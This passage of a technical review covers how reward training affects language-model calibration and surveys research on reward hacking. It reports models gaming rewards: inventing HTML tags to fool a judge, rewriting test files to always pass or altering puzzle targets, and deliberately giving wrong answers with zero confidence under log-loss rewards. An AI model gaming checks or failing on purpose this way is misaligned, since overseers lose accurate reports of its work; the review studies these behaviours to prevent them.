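Li and colleagues credit the shape of the penalty, which caps the penalty for raising a token's probability but still resists lowering one with a force that grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. But the skewed penalty is also much weaker overall. Their gradient formula implies that its pull on a token whose probability has moved only slightly from the reference is (1 − α)² times the ordinary pull, or one twenty-fifth at α = 0.8. They set β to 0.04 for both penalties, so for small changes the skewed penalty acts like an ordinary one with a β of 0.0016. When a token's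 probability has halved, the skewed penalty's pull is about 14 times weaker than the ordinary one. The comparison therefore can't show whether an ordinary penalty with a smaller β would have done as well.

Their test of different values of α makes that alternative plausible. At α = 0.9, the pull near the reference is a hundredth as strong as the ordinary penalty's, yet the 3B model's ECE was 0.138, compared with 0.125 under the ordinary penalty and 0.210 with no penalty. A very weak pull toward the reference may be enough to protect answers on subjects that the reward does not cover.

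### Why studies disagree about the harm

Other studies report anything from severe damage to a slight improvement. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that Anthropic's early RLHF models looked badly miscalibrated. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* that applying RLHF after instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on instructions and responses) did no significant further harm. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) found in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* that RLVR left models extremely overconfident, although their ECE fell. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with false claims and found almost no change in calibration.

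| Study | Starting model | Measure of confidence | KL penalty | ECE before and after reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B base | Agreement among ten samples | None, or β = 0.04 | 0.102 to 0.210 without, 0.125 with |
| Kadavath and colleagues | Anthropic base models | Probability of the answer option | Not varied | Shown only as curves |
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B after instruction tuning | Probability of the predicted token | Not varied | No significant change |
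| Yaldiz and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Probability of the answer token after reasoning | None | 0.168 to 0.148 |
| Sahoo | Qwen3-8B | Probability among four options, without reasoning | β = 0.1 | 0.097 to 0.103 |

The figures for Yaldiz and colleagues are from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and are typical of their results. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 500 examples of either common-sense questions or content moderation, and tested each trained model on two datasets. GRPO raised accuracy and lowered ECE in all 12 cases, but average confidence hardly changed. On CommonsenseQA, the 8B model's ECE fell only because its accuracy rose from 81% to 84%. Its average confidence was about 97% before training and 99% afterwards.

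Confidence was so high because of how Yaldiz and colleagues measured it. The model reasons first and then writes a letter such as "B", and they used the probability of that letter as the model's confidence. Even before training, the final letter had a probability above 0.99 in at least 94% of sampled responses. They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The final token copies the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability is weak evidence of whether the reasoning is right. Because every sampled response was already near-certain, GRPO also had no better-calibrated responses to reinforce.

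Supervised fine-tuning produced far better calibration in the same study, with an ECE of 0.060 for the 8B model on CommonsenseQA. It trains with log loss on the right answer, so the result agrees with the theory. However, the fine-tuned models answered without reasoning first, so the methods differ in what the confidence score measures as well as in the training objective.

When confidence is measured by agreement among samples, reward training could improve calibration on one task and worsen it on another. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question, at a temperature of 1, in more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style. When base models reasoned through grade-school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples, so these models were underconfident. Reward training that concentrated the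 samples on the right answer would lower their ECE. The same concentration on trivia questions, where base models start out well calibrated, would raise it.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models using three ways of asking for confidence. The instruction-tuned models were significantly worse calibrated under all three, whatever the chat format, so the choice of measure doesn't explain all of the harm to calibration.

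Zhu and colleagues also started RLHF from a model that was already miscalibrated. They had first tuned LLaMA-7B on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and responses generated by an OpenAI model, and calibration got worse with each pass through the data. A more varied dataset written by volunteers did less harm. They then ran RLHF on the Alpaca model for three epochs using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA had also limited the damage during instruction tuning, where ECE often rose by only about 0.001 as training continued. Their result therefore shows only that light RLHF did not make an already miscalibrated model worse, not that RLHF would preserve the calibration of a well-calibrated base model.

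Nakkiran and colleagues found nearly the opposite in three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and the supervised fine-tuned version were both fairly well calibrated, but the version further trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) was significantly worse. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and its loss is derived from the optimum of a KL-regularized objective, so it also includes a reference model. The two studies differ in their instruction data, preference training method and measure of confidence, and any of these could explain the disagreement. In both, though, calibration worsened during a stage that itself used a reference model or a log loss. Alpaca tuning used log loss on narrow, synthetic text, and calibration on that text need not carry over to other questions.

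Sahoo's experiment used the most worrying reward but found the smallest effect. Sahoo gave the model wrong answers to trivia questions and asked it to agree with them. The model received a reward of 1 for agreeing, −1 for contradicting the answer and 0.2 for anything else, with up to 0.5 more for words such as "definitely". After 750 steps of GRPO, Sahoo tested the model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in five school and academic subjects. ECE rose by 0.006, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), and accuracy barely changed.

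The experiment didn't produce the "calibration collapse" named in the paper's title, and without a run that omitted the KL penalty, it can't show that the penalty prevented one. The model seldom agreed with false claims even at the start. It corrected them in two of three sampled prompts, so GRPO had few agreeable responses to reinforce. The test questions also contained no user opinion to agree with. A model could learn to flatter users and still give calibrated probabilities on such questions, so the test could miss the kind of dishonesty that the reward encouraged.

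The evidence of harm is more consistent with right-or-wrong rewards. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) also reports that ordinary reinforcement learning with these rewards worsened calibration, and that adding a calibration term to the reward improved it.

### What rescaling the temperature can repair

Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired the calibration of their RLHF models with temperature scaling, which requires no further training. It divides the model's logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities, by a number T. At T = 2.5, a 99% probability on one of two options becomes 86%. Using this same value on three different tests moved the calibration curves close to the diagonal on all of them. Their policy came from an earlier Anthropic training recipe, and they did not vary its KL penalty.

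*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the usual way to choose T, which is to minimize log loss on a set of questions with known answers. The repair thus uses a predictive objective to fit a single parameter after reward training.

The worked case shows why one parameter can be enough. If answer A is right with probability p and the reference is calibrated, training under a KL penalty adds (2p − 1)/β to the log odds of A. When p is not too extreme, 2p − 1 is roughly half the original log odds. Training therefore multiplies the log odds by about 1 + 1/(2β), which is 6 at β = 0.1, and dividing by the same number nearly restores the original values.

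| Original confidence | After reward training | After scaling with T = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 92% | 60% |
| 70% | 99% | 69% |
| 90% | 99.996% | 85% |

Adjusting the temperature repairs calibration only if training preserves the ranking of questions by confidence, and it requires exact probabilities rather than a few samples. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature can't fix, and later results show several such distortions.

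Different tasks can need opposite temperature corrections. When Nakkiran and colleagues had instruction-tuned models reason step by step, the models were underconfident on grade-school mathematics and overconfident on harder problems. Correcting underconfidence requires T below 1, while correcting overconfidence requires T above 1. A developer could fit a separate temperature for each kind of question, but would need labelled examples of each and a way to tell which kind a new question is.

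Temperature scaling also cannot restore information that the confidence scores no longer carry. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty, then asked it to state its confidence on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. When they applied temperature scaling to the stated confidences, the best temperature was about 47.9, which turns 90% into 51% and 99% into 52%. The confidences had ranged from 50% to 100%, and scaling moved them all to between 50% and 62%. This brings the average confidence closer to the model's accuracy, but a doctor deciding which answers to check would still see them ranked in the same order. Luo and colleagues note that any rescaling that preserves the order has this limit.

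*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) reports a similar limit for models answering yes-or-no questions about whether one thing directly causes another. Higher temperatures reduced the ECE and Brier score of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma model but made less difference to Qwen2.5-72B, which was already better calibrated. Changing the temperature barely affected AUROC for either model and could not correct wrong answers.

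Sahoo used a more flexible correction, matrix scaling, which fits 20 parameters to the log probabilities of the four options and can change which option ranks first. Fitting it on 200 questions lowered the sycophancy-trained model's ECE on the other 800 from 0.107 to 0.042 and raised its accuracy from 54% to 57%. The untrained model's ECE also fell, from 0.101 to 0.060. This method only works when the answers come from a fixed list.

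Even an ordinary temperature is harder to use for long answers. Raising it during the reasoning affects every step, which can change the quality of the reasoning as well as the spread of the final answers. Applying it only to the final answer letter avoids this, but in Yaldiz and colleagues' models that letter just repeats the conclusion of the reasoning.

Adjusting the temperature can't undo most of the damage reported in CARE-RFT. The 3B model's score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.489 to 0.350 without a KL penalty, but only to 0.480 with one. A well-chosen temperature could lower the unpenalized model's confidence to match its accuracy, but the model would still pick the wrong option on 65% of the questions.

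## Rewarding calibrated answers directly

The methods so far are meant to keep a model calibrated by holding it close to an earlier predictor. A developer can instead reward calibration directly, by having the model state its confidence with each answer and making the reward depend on how well that confidence fits the outcome. The old predictive loss may then be unnecessary, at least for calibration.

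### Scoring rules as rewards

A scoring rule grades a stated probability against what happened. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a worse one. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper.

Suppose a model gives answer A, which is right 60% of the time. If it outputs a confidence of 0.6, its squared error is 0.16 when it is right and 0.36 when it is wrong, or 0.24 on average. If it outputs 1.0, the average is 0.40. An ordinary right-or-wrong reward averages 0.6 in both cases.

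*Beyond Binary Rewards* combines the two in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q the stated confidence, the reward is

$$
R = c-(q-c)^2
$$

The model in the example now earns 0.36 on average for stating a confidence of 0.6 and 0.20 for stating 1.0. The paper's theorem has two parts. For any given answer, stating the true chance of being right earns the highest average reward. Among answers stated with that confidence, the one most likely to be right earns the most. An answer with a chance p of being right, stated accurately, earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, which rises with p. Answer B, right 40% of the time, would earn only 0.16.

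The reward needs the correctness term because, under the Brier score alone, the best policy is to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state a confidence of zero. When the researchers trained a model with only that score, its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration was perfect.

The correctness term must also outweigh anything the model could gain by failing on purpose. Let λ be the reward for a right answer, and let S(p,1) and S(p,0) be the penalties for stating p when right and when wrong. The expected reward of a calibrated answer changes with p at the rate λ − [S(p,1) − S(p,0)], which must not be negative. For the Brier score, the difference in penalties is 1 − 2p, so λ = 1 is enough. For log loss, it is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite λ is enough. With log loss and λ = 1, a calibrated answer that is right 60% of the time has an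 expected reward of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, while a deliberate error with zero confidence gets 0. Failing on purpose gives the higher reward whenever the model's chance of success is below about 65%.

Log loss doesn't cause this problem in pretraining because the model has no control over which text comes next, whereas here it generates the answer and then predicts whether that answer is correct.

The failure appeared in a toy task where a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to guess the next draw. With log loss in the reward, the model gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. With the Brier score, it guessed right 34% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, the log-loss version did not fail this way, but its accuracy was 2.6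 points lower than the Brier version's.

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) did find this kind of gaming on realistic datasets, where models failed selectively. They also generalize the theorem to rewards for correctness that vary with confidence. Besides being proper, a safe reward must be at least as high for a right answer as for a wrong one when confidence is close to zero. Doubling the weight of the Brier term breaks this condition, because a right answer with zero confidence would then receive −1 and a wrong one 0.

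Safe rewards can still differ in which mistakes they punish most. Tan and colleagues tested one that gives q, the model's stated confidence, for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one. For a model that is right 60% of the time, stating 0.8 instead of 0.6 lowers the expected reward by 0.077, while stating 0.4 lowers it by 0.038. The Brier term lowers it by 0.04 in either case. In their experiments, models tended to err in the direction that the reward punished less. A developer who worries most about overconfidence could therefore choose a reward that punishes it more than underconfidence.

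### RLCR within and beyond its training domain

The main experiments in *Beyond Binary Rewards* started from the Qwen2.5-7B base model and used no KL penalty. One set of models trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, from which the researchers had removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. Another set trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. The last two columns average results over six other datasets for the first set of models and five for the second.

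| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (HotpotQA test) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (mathematics test) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

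All of these ECE values are for stated confidence, which was already poor in the base model, so anchoring to that model could not have made it good. After training on correctness alone, the model's stated confidence was close to 100% on almost every HotpotQA question, so its ECE of 0.37 is just its error rate. Its AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level. RLCR raised this to 0.69, and to 0.68 on the other datasets.

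The averages include a misleading result on CommonsenseQA. The model trained only on correctness looked well calibrated there because it always stated a confidence between 85% and 100%, and every model scored about 90%.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. Prompting the correctness-trained model to do this lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model still reached 0.09 without writing the analysis.

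The benefit shrank on unfamiliar questions, and an ECE of 0.21 is still high. On those questions, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1. The in-domain gain also depended on the starting model. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR lowered ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23.

A separate classifier did nearly as well as RLCR within the training domain. The researchers trained a second 7-billion-parameter network with log loss to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right, and its ECE was 0.07. On other datasets its AUROC was 0.58, well below RLCR's 0.68, and using it requires running two large models. Training on prediction can therefore provide calibrated confidence after reward training, but the targets have to be the correctness of the model's own answers rather than ordinary text.

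### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that rewards like RLCR's set accuracy against calibration. They consider a model whose average confidence exceeds its accuracy and whose more confident responses are more often right. Improving its calibration requires lowering its average confidence. Training can do this by making the confident responses less frequent, but that also lowers accuracy. They prove that the accuracy and calibration gradients have a negative inner product under a metric that measures training steps by how much they change the model's output probabilities.

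This doesn't contradict the RLCR theorem, which concerns the best possible policy. Two objectives can have the same best policy and still conflict at individual training steps.

The conflict also depends on a narrow definition of calibration. The proof treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target when it computes the calibration gradient, but an overconfident model can also close the gap between confidence and accuracy by becoming more accurate. If the calibration objective is the square of that gap, using average confidence, including this effect removes the conflict, because the covariance between correctness and confidence can't exceed the variance of correctness. RLCR also scores each response separately. A right answer earns between 0 and 1 and a wrong one between −1 and 0, so a wrong answer never earns more than a right one.

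A combined reward can still interfere with learning because of how it assigns credit. Suppose a model gives two right answers to a question, one with confidence 0.5 and one with 0.9. The answers receive rewards of 0.75 and 0.99. GRPO compares each reward with their average, 0.87, so it makes the whole first response less likely, including its correct reasoning.

DCPO, a method proposed by Ma and colleagues, avoids this. It rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness, and the tokens that state the confidence only for calibration. The calibration reward is the negative of the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target is the average of the response's own correctness (1 or 0) and the share of correct answers among the eight responses to the same question.

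They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics without a KL penalty and averaged the results over five benchmarks, using stated confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO without separate credit | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

The GRPO model scored 60.4% when the prompt did not ask for its confidence. DCPO roughly matched this ordinary training, while RLCR scored about four points lower. On a set of programming problems, RLCR solved 26.7%, compared with 32.0% for GRPO and 31.4% for DCPO. RLCR's developers found a loss of less than one point. The size of the accuracy loss therefore seems to depend on the setup, but assigning credit separately clearly helped in this one.

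Separation also has a weakness in DCPO, whose reward is not proper, as Tan and colleagues point out. In the worked example, the expected absolute error is 0.48 for a stated confidence of 0.6 and only 0.40 for 1.0, so absolute error rewards overconfidence. DCPO's mixed target reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, the target is 0.8 after a right answer and 0.3 after a wrong one, and the best confidence to state is 0.8. Ma and colleagues' theorem on the calibration of separately trained confidence assumes a strictly proper rule, so it doesn't cover the reward they used. The obvious next test would be to combine separate credit with a Brier reward.

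*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports something close to that test. The researchers applied a Brier reward to a model already trained on correctness, but only to the text after its answer. The model kept its accuracy, but its ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR, and its AUROC was only 0.53. However, this model was trained for calibration after correctness, while DCPO trains both at once.

### Abstaining at a chosen level of risk

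Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model, in the question, the penalty for a wrong answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a training method. Each prompt included a threshold t, drawn at random between 0 and 1. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost t/(1 − t) points, which is 3 points at t = 0.75. The best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds t.

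This direct version failed. The model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and it refused too much even when errors cost nothing.

They then asked the model to state its confidence instead of deciding whether to abstain, so that a user's software can suppress any answer whose confidence is below the user's threshold. For training, they rescaled the rewards to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, where t is the threshold, and averaged them over all thresholds. A right answer with confidence q gets 1 at thresholds below q and 2t − 1 at thresholds above q, which averages to 2q − q². A wrong answer averages −q². These are the same rewards as in RLCR, so rewarding calibrated confidence is equivalent to training for every level of risk at once.

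Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with this reward and tested it on 100 very hard competition problems. A smoothed version of ECE was 0.177, compared with 0.560 after ordinary reward training, and accuracy was slightly higher (39.5% against 36.1%). On SimpleQA, which has factual questions rather than mathematics problems, the smoothed ECE fell from 0.821 before training to 0.459 and AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, while accuracy stayed at about 6%. The model's confidence had become better at separating right answers from wrong ones even outside mathematics, but the model remained badly overconfident.

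They also tested the critic, a second network that many developers already train because PPO uses it to predict how much reward a response will earn. When rewards are 1 or 0, the critic's squared error is a Brier score. On the competition problems, the critic's smoothed ECE was 0.061, the best of any method they tried. Its calibration carried over poorly to SimpleQA, where its smoothed ECE was 0.665, worse than that of the trained model's stated confidence.

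### Confidence in preference training

Rewards learned from human preferences may favour confident wording. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) appended random confidence scores to existing responses and evaluated them with reward models. When two copies of a response differed only in the confidence score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with high confidence, even if human raters had rejected the response.

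Their correction, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model on such copies. The reward model learns to score high confidence above low confidence for the response that people preferred, and the reverse for the one they rejected. With Llama3-8B, this lowered ECE on grade-school mathematics by 6.4 percentage points relative to ordinary PPO and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. The method requires no answer key, but it teaches the language model to express confidence that people would prefer a response, which matches confidence that the response is true only where people prefer true answers.

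A second variant, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its scores. It adds a bonus proportional to the stated confidence minus 0.5, multiplied by how far the response scores above a running average. Because this bonus is linear in confidence, a model that fully optimized it would state 100% whenever it expected an above-average score and 0% otherwise. Leng and colleagues still measured better calibration with PPO-C than with ordinary PPO.

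In *CATTO*, Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2026) work on token probabilities instead, adding a calibration loss to DPO. At each position, the loss pushes the probability of the model's top-ranked token up if that token is correct and down if it is not. They trained Qwen3-4B on five classification and multiple-choice tasks. ECE fell by 2 to 8 percentage points compared with DPO alone, and accuracy changed little. When they trained on one benchmark and tested on five others, ECE fell by 1 to 10 points but stayed between 16% and 31%.

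CATTO's loss has the same absolute-error form as DCPO's reward. In the worked case, the loss for preferred responses is smallest at P(A) = 1. The improvement may come partly from the opposite target CATTO sets for rejected responses. Parikh and colleagues leave open-ended writing, where correctness is harder to assign to single tokens, for later work.

### Compared with anchoring to a predictor

Most calibration rewards require labels showing which answers are correct, whereas a KL penalty requires no answer key and a pretraining mix requires only text. Sahoo points out that such labels are usually unavailable for open-ended writing. These rewards are therefore better suited to mathematics, code and factual questions with short answers than to essays or advice, where false confidence can also do harm.

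On untrained topics, anchoring mainly preserves the earlier model's calibration. In the CARE-RFT experiments, a small KL penalty kept the ECE on TruthfulQA close to the base model's. RLCR roughly halved the base model's ECE on unfamiliar datasets. These figures don't show which method transfers better, because the RLCR experiments measured stated confidence, which was poorly calibrated in the base model, and the CARE-RFT experiments measured agreement among samples, which was already well calibrated.

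The two approaches also calibrate different kinds of confidence. At the optimum of the RLCR reward, the model in the worked example answers A every time and states 60% confidence. That stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the agreement among its samples is 100%. A model could thus report its uncertainty accurately even though its token probabilities had collapsed, and software that relies on those probabilities would still treat the answer as certain. Log loss can calibrate the token probabilities without calibrating the confidence that the model states.

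*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) bases its reward on agreement among the model's samples, rewarding right answers that match the other samples and wrong answers that don't. Used alone, this reward can favor wrong answers. If every sample is different and only one is right, the right answer gets the lowest reward because no other sample matches it. The method therefore adds a reward for correctness, as RLCR does.

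No published study seems to have directly compared a calibration reward with a KL penalty or a pretraining mix. RLCR and DCPO were both developed without a KL penalty. *Double-Calibration* (2026) uses both a calibration reward and a KL penalty, which shows that the two are compatible but not how much each contributes. CATTO adds its calibration loss to DPO, which already includes a reference model, so its gains suggest that anchoring to a reference model leaves room for improvement. Parikh and colleagues did not test the loss without the reference model.

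*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports a failure that anchoring might have prevented. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 500 written analyses of uncertainty before applying RLCR to mathematics. Its calibration improved, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning but then gave an unrelated number as its final answer. A one-line warning in the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%. The researchers suspect that a small KL penalty or more varied training questions would have prevented the problem, but they tested neither.

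## Experiments on reward hacking and unwanted generalization

To test whether a KL penalty prevents reward hacking, researchers need a second measure of success that isn't used in training, because the training reward rises whether the model is improving at the task or exploiting flaws in the reward.

### True reward against distance from the starting model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) kept the cost of such a measurement low by using a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels, trained GPT-3 models to score well on a proxy, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

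The proxy score kept rising during reinforcement learning, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$
R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)
$$

where a and b are fitted constants. The peak is at log d = a/b − 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the gold score peaks at a divergence of about 20 nats, and with b = 0.33 at about 58. Larger proxies had a smaller b and nearly the same a, so a model could move further from its starting point before the gold score fell. Raising the size of the trained model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly moved the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds that the best KL budget must also depend on how many human comparisons the proxy learned from.

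Independent, normally distributed noise added to the gold score can't explain the decline. With such a proxy, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. The proxy's errors must have been of another kind, such as the heavy-tailed or dependent errors that Kwa and colleagues analysed.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they varied its coefficient, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. A larger penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve, so they compare its effect to stopping early. At a given distance, the penalized models had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

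A safe distance for one method is also a poor guide to a safe distance for another. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, has a divergence of only about 6 nats at n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence for the same improvement. Including the reference model in the loss doesn't remove the peak either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

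### Exploitable and exact rewards

Later experiments suggest that a KL penalty can do more than early stopping does. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports experiments on Qwen2.5 models trained with three kinds of reward. The reward came from a reward model trained on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences, a program that checked answers to grade-school mathematics problems, or a small language model that judged such answers after seeing the correct answer. The table gives win rates against reference responses for the preference reward and true accuracy for the other two, in per cent.

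| Reward | Size | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Preferences | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Preferences | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
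| Model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

In the preference experiments, the researchers stopped every run early based on its win rate during training, and the penalized models still did better by 4 to 9 points. This suggests that the penalty does more than mimic early stopping, unless the stopping rule ended the unpenalized runs at poor points.

The penalty mattered most when the reward was easiest to exploit. Models trained without a penalty learned to get high scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with almost no right answers. When the exact program provided the reward, the penalty made no real difference to the larger model and lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points.

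Gradient regularization, which uses no reference model, did best in every row. It penalizes the squared size of the reward gradient, which steers training towards regions where small changes to the parameters hardly change the reward. The rationale is that exploits tend to be sharp peaks, where a slight change in the output loses the reward. In these tests, gradient regularization was therefore a better defence against this kind of hacking than anchoring to a predictor.

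The same researchers also tried replacing the reference model with the current model at regular intervals. In theory, the optimum after i resets is the same as under a single penalty of β/i. In practice, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate on a summarization task from 62% to 78%, and no fixed β did as well. Evidently, performance depends on how a model moves away from its starting point as well as how far it moves. However, these experiments measured only how well the models did the task and did not count hacks.

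### A few bad examples

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task that let them count cheating exactly. The model has to combine numbers such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, using each once, to make 57. It receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it can edit both. Training rewards the model when the test passes, while the researchers separately check the answer against the original puzzle.

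The researchers trained eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters using GRPO. When training started from the released versions, only two models learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini and repeated the experiment. They kept every solution that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% (fewer than 200) that passed by cheating. The models still cheated very rarely after fine-tuning, but several learned to cheat routinely during reward training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles, while Llama-3.1-8B, which had the same fine-tuning, stayed near zero.

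The demonstrations also affected how the models cheated. On the puzzle above, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replaced the test with a function that always returns "True". Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat from reward alone, found an expression equal to 175 and changed the target to 175.

Cheating spread beyond the puzzles. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, another language model judged whether programs that passed the visible tests had cheated. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share judged to have cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. The model now used shortcuts other than rewriting the test, such as returning whatever constant the visible tests expected.

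Fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions minimizes log loss, so the model learned the hack through the predictive objective, and reward training amplified it. Khalifa and colleagues did not vary a KL penalty, but the formula for the penalized optimum suggests its likely effect. Suppose the fine-tuned model is the reference and cheats once in a thousand attempts. After reward training with the penalty, right answers would still outnumber cheats by 400 to 1 on a puzzle that the reference solves 40% of the time, but at β = 0.1 cheating would rise to 96% of attempts on a puzzle that it never solves. A penalty could thus stop cheating from displacing honest solutions, but it would do little to prevent cheating on problems the model can't solve.

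Removing the cheating solutions before fine-tuning worked best of the remedies tested. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reward training, and the model solved about 78% of puzzles honestly, the highest rate for any remedy. This requires checking every solution against the true answer, but only once. Reducing the reward whenever the model tampered with a file also worked, and the largest reduction lowered cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Telling the model not to touch the test suppressed cheating too, but the stricter version of the instruction reduced the rate of honest solutions to zero.

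### Errors that the model already makes

A model can learn some hacks without demonstrations because it already makes the mistakes involved. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass all of a task's tests. MBPP+ adds about a hundred tests per task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model for 400 steps without a KL penalty, rewarding it with either the original tests or the extra ones.

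Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and measured how often programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This check predicted where training would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the tasks it flagged, 46% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the others. Some of those failures were caused by faults in the extra tests, but a full audit found that about half of the programs were actually wrong.

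The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow during training, nor did it in 800-step runs with two other models. Zhang also checked the untrained models on 11 tasks with persistent errors. On 9 of them, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted programs as it was after training. Zhang concludes that training selected errors the models already made, rather than teaching them to exploit the tests. The models trained on the weaker tests did only 0.2 percentage points worse on new problems.

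The evidence comes from small models and short runs, and Zhang labels the analysis of the untrained models exploratory. Those models had already been instruction-tuned, so the errors may not come from pretraining.

These errors persisted without an anchor. Theory suggests that an anchor would also have preserved them, because the optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps the original model's odds between equally rewarded answers.

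### How hacks spread, and what a stronger penalty does

Cheating increased greatly in Countdown-Code but not in Zhang's experiments. A multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues suggests an explanation. When questions share parameters, training on a question where a wrong answer is accepted makes that answer more likely on every question, and training on one where it is rejected makes it less likely. This could explain the difference because the errors in Zhang's tests are specific to single tasks, whereas rewriting the test file works on every puzzle. Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and have not tested it on language models.

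The learning rate also mattered. When all 64 questions accepted the same wrong answer, that answer's share of accepted answers rose by 3 percentage points on average at one learning rate and by 60 points at a rate three times as high.

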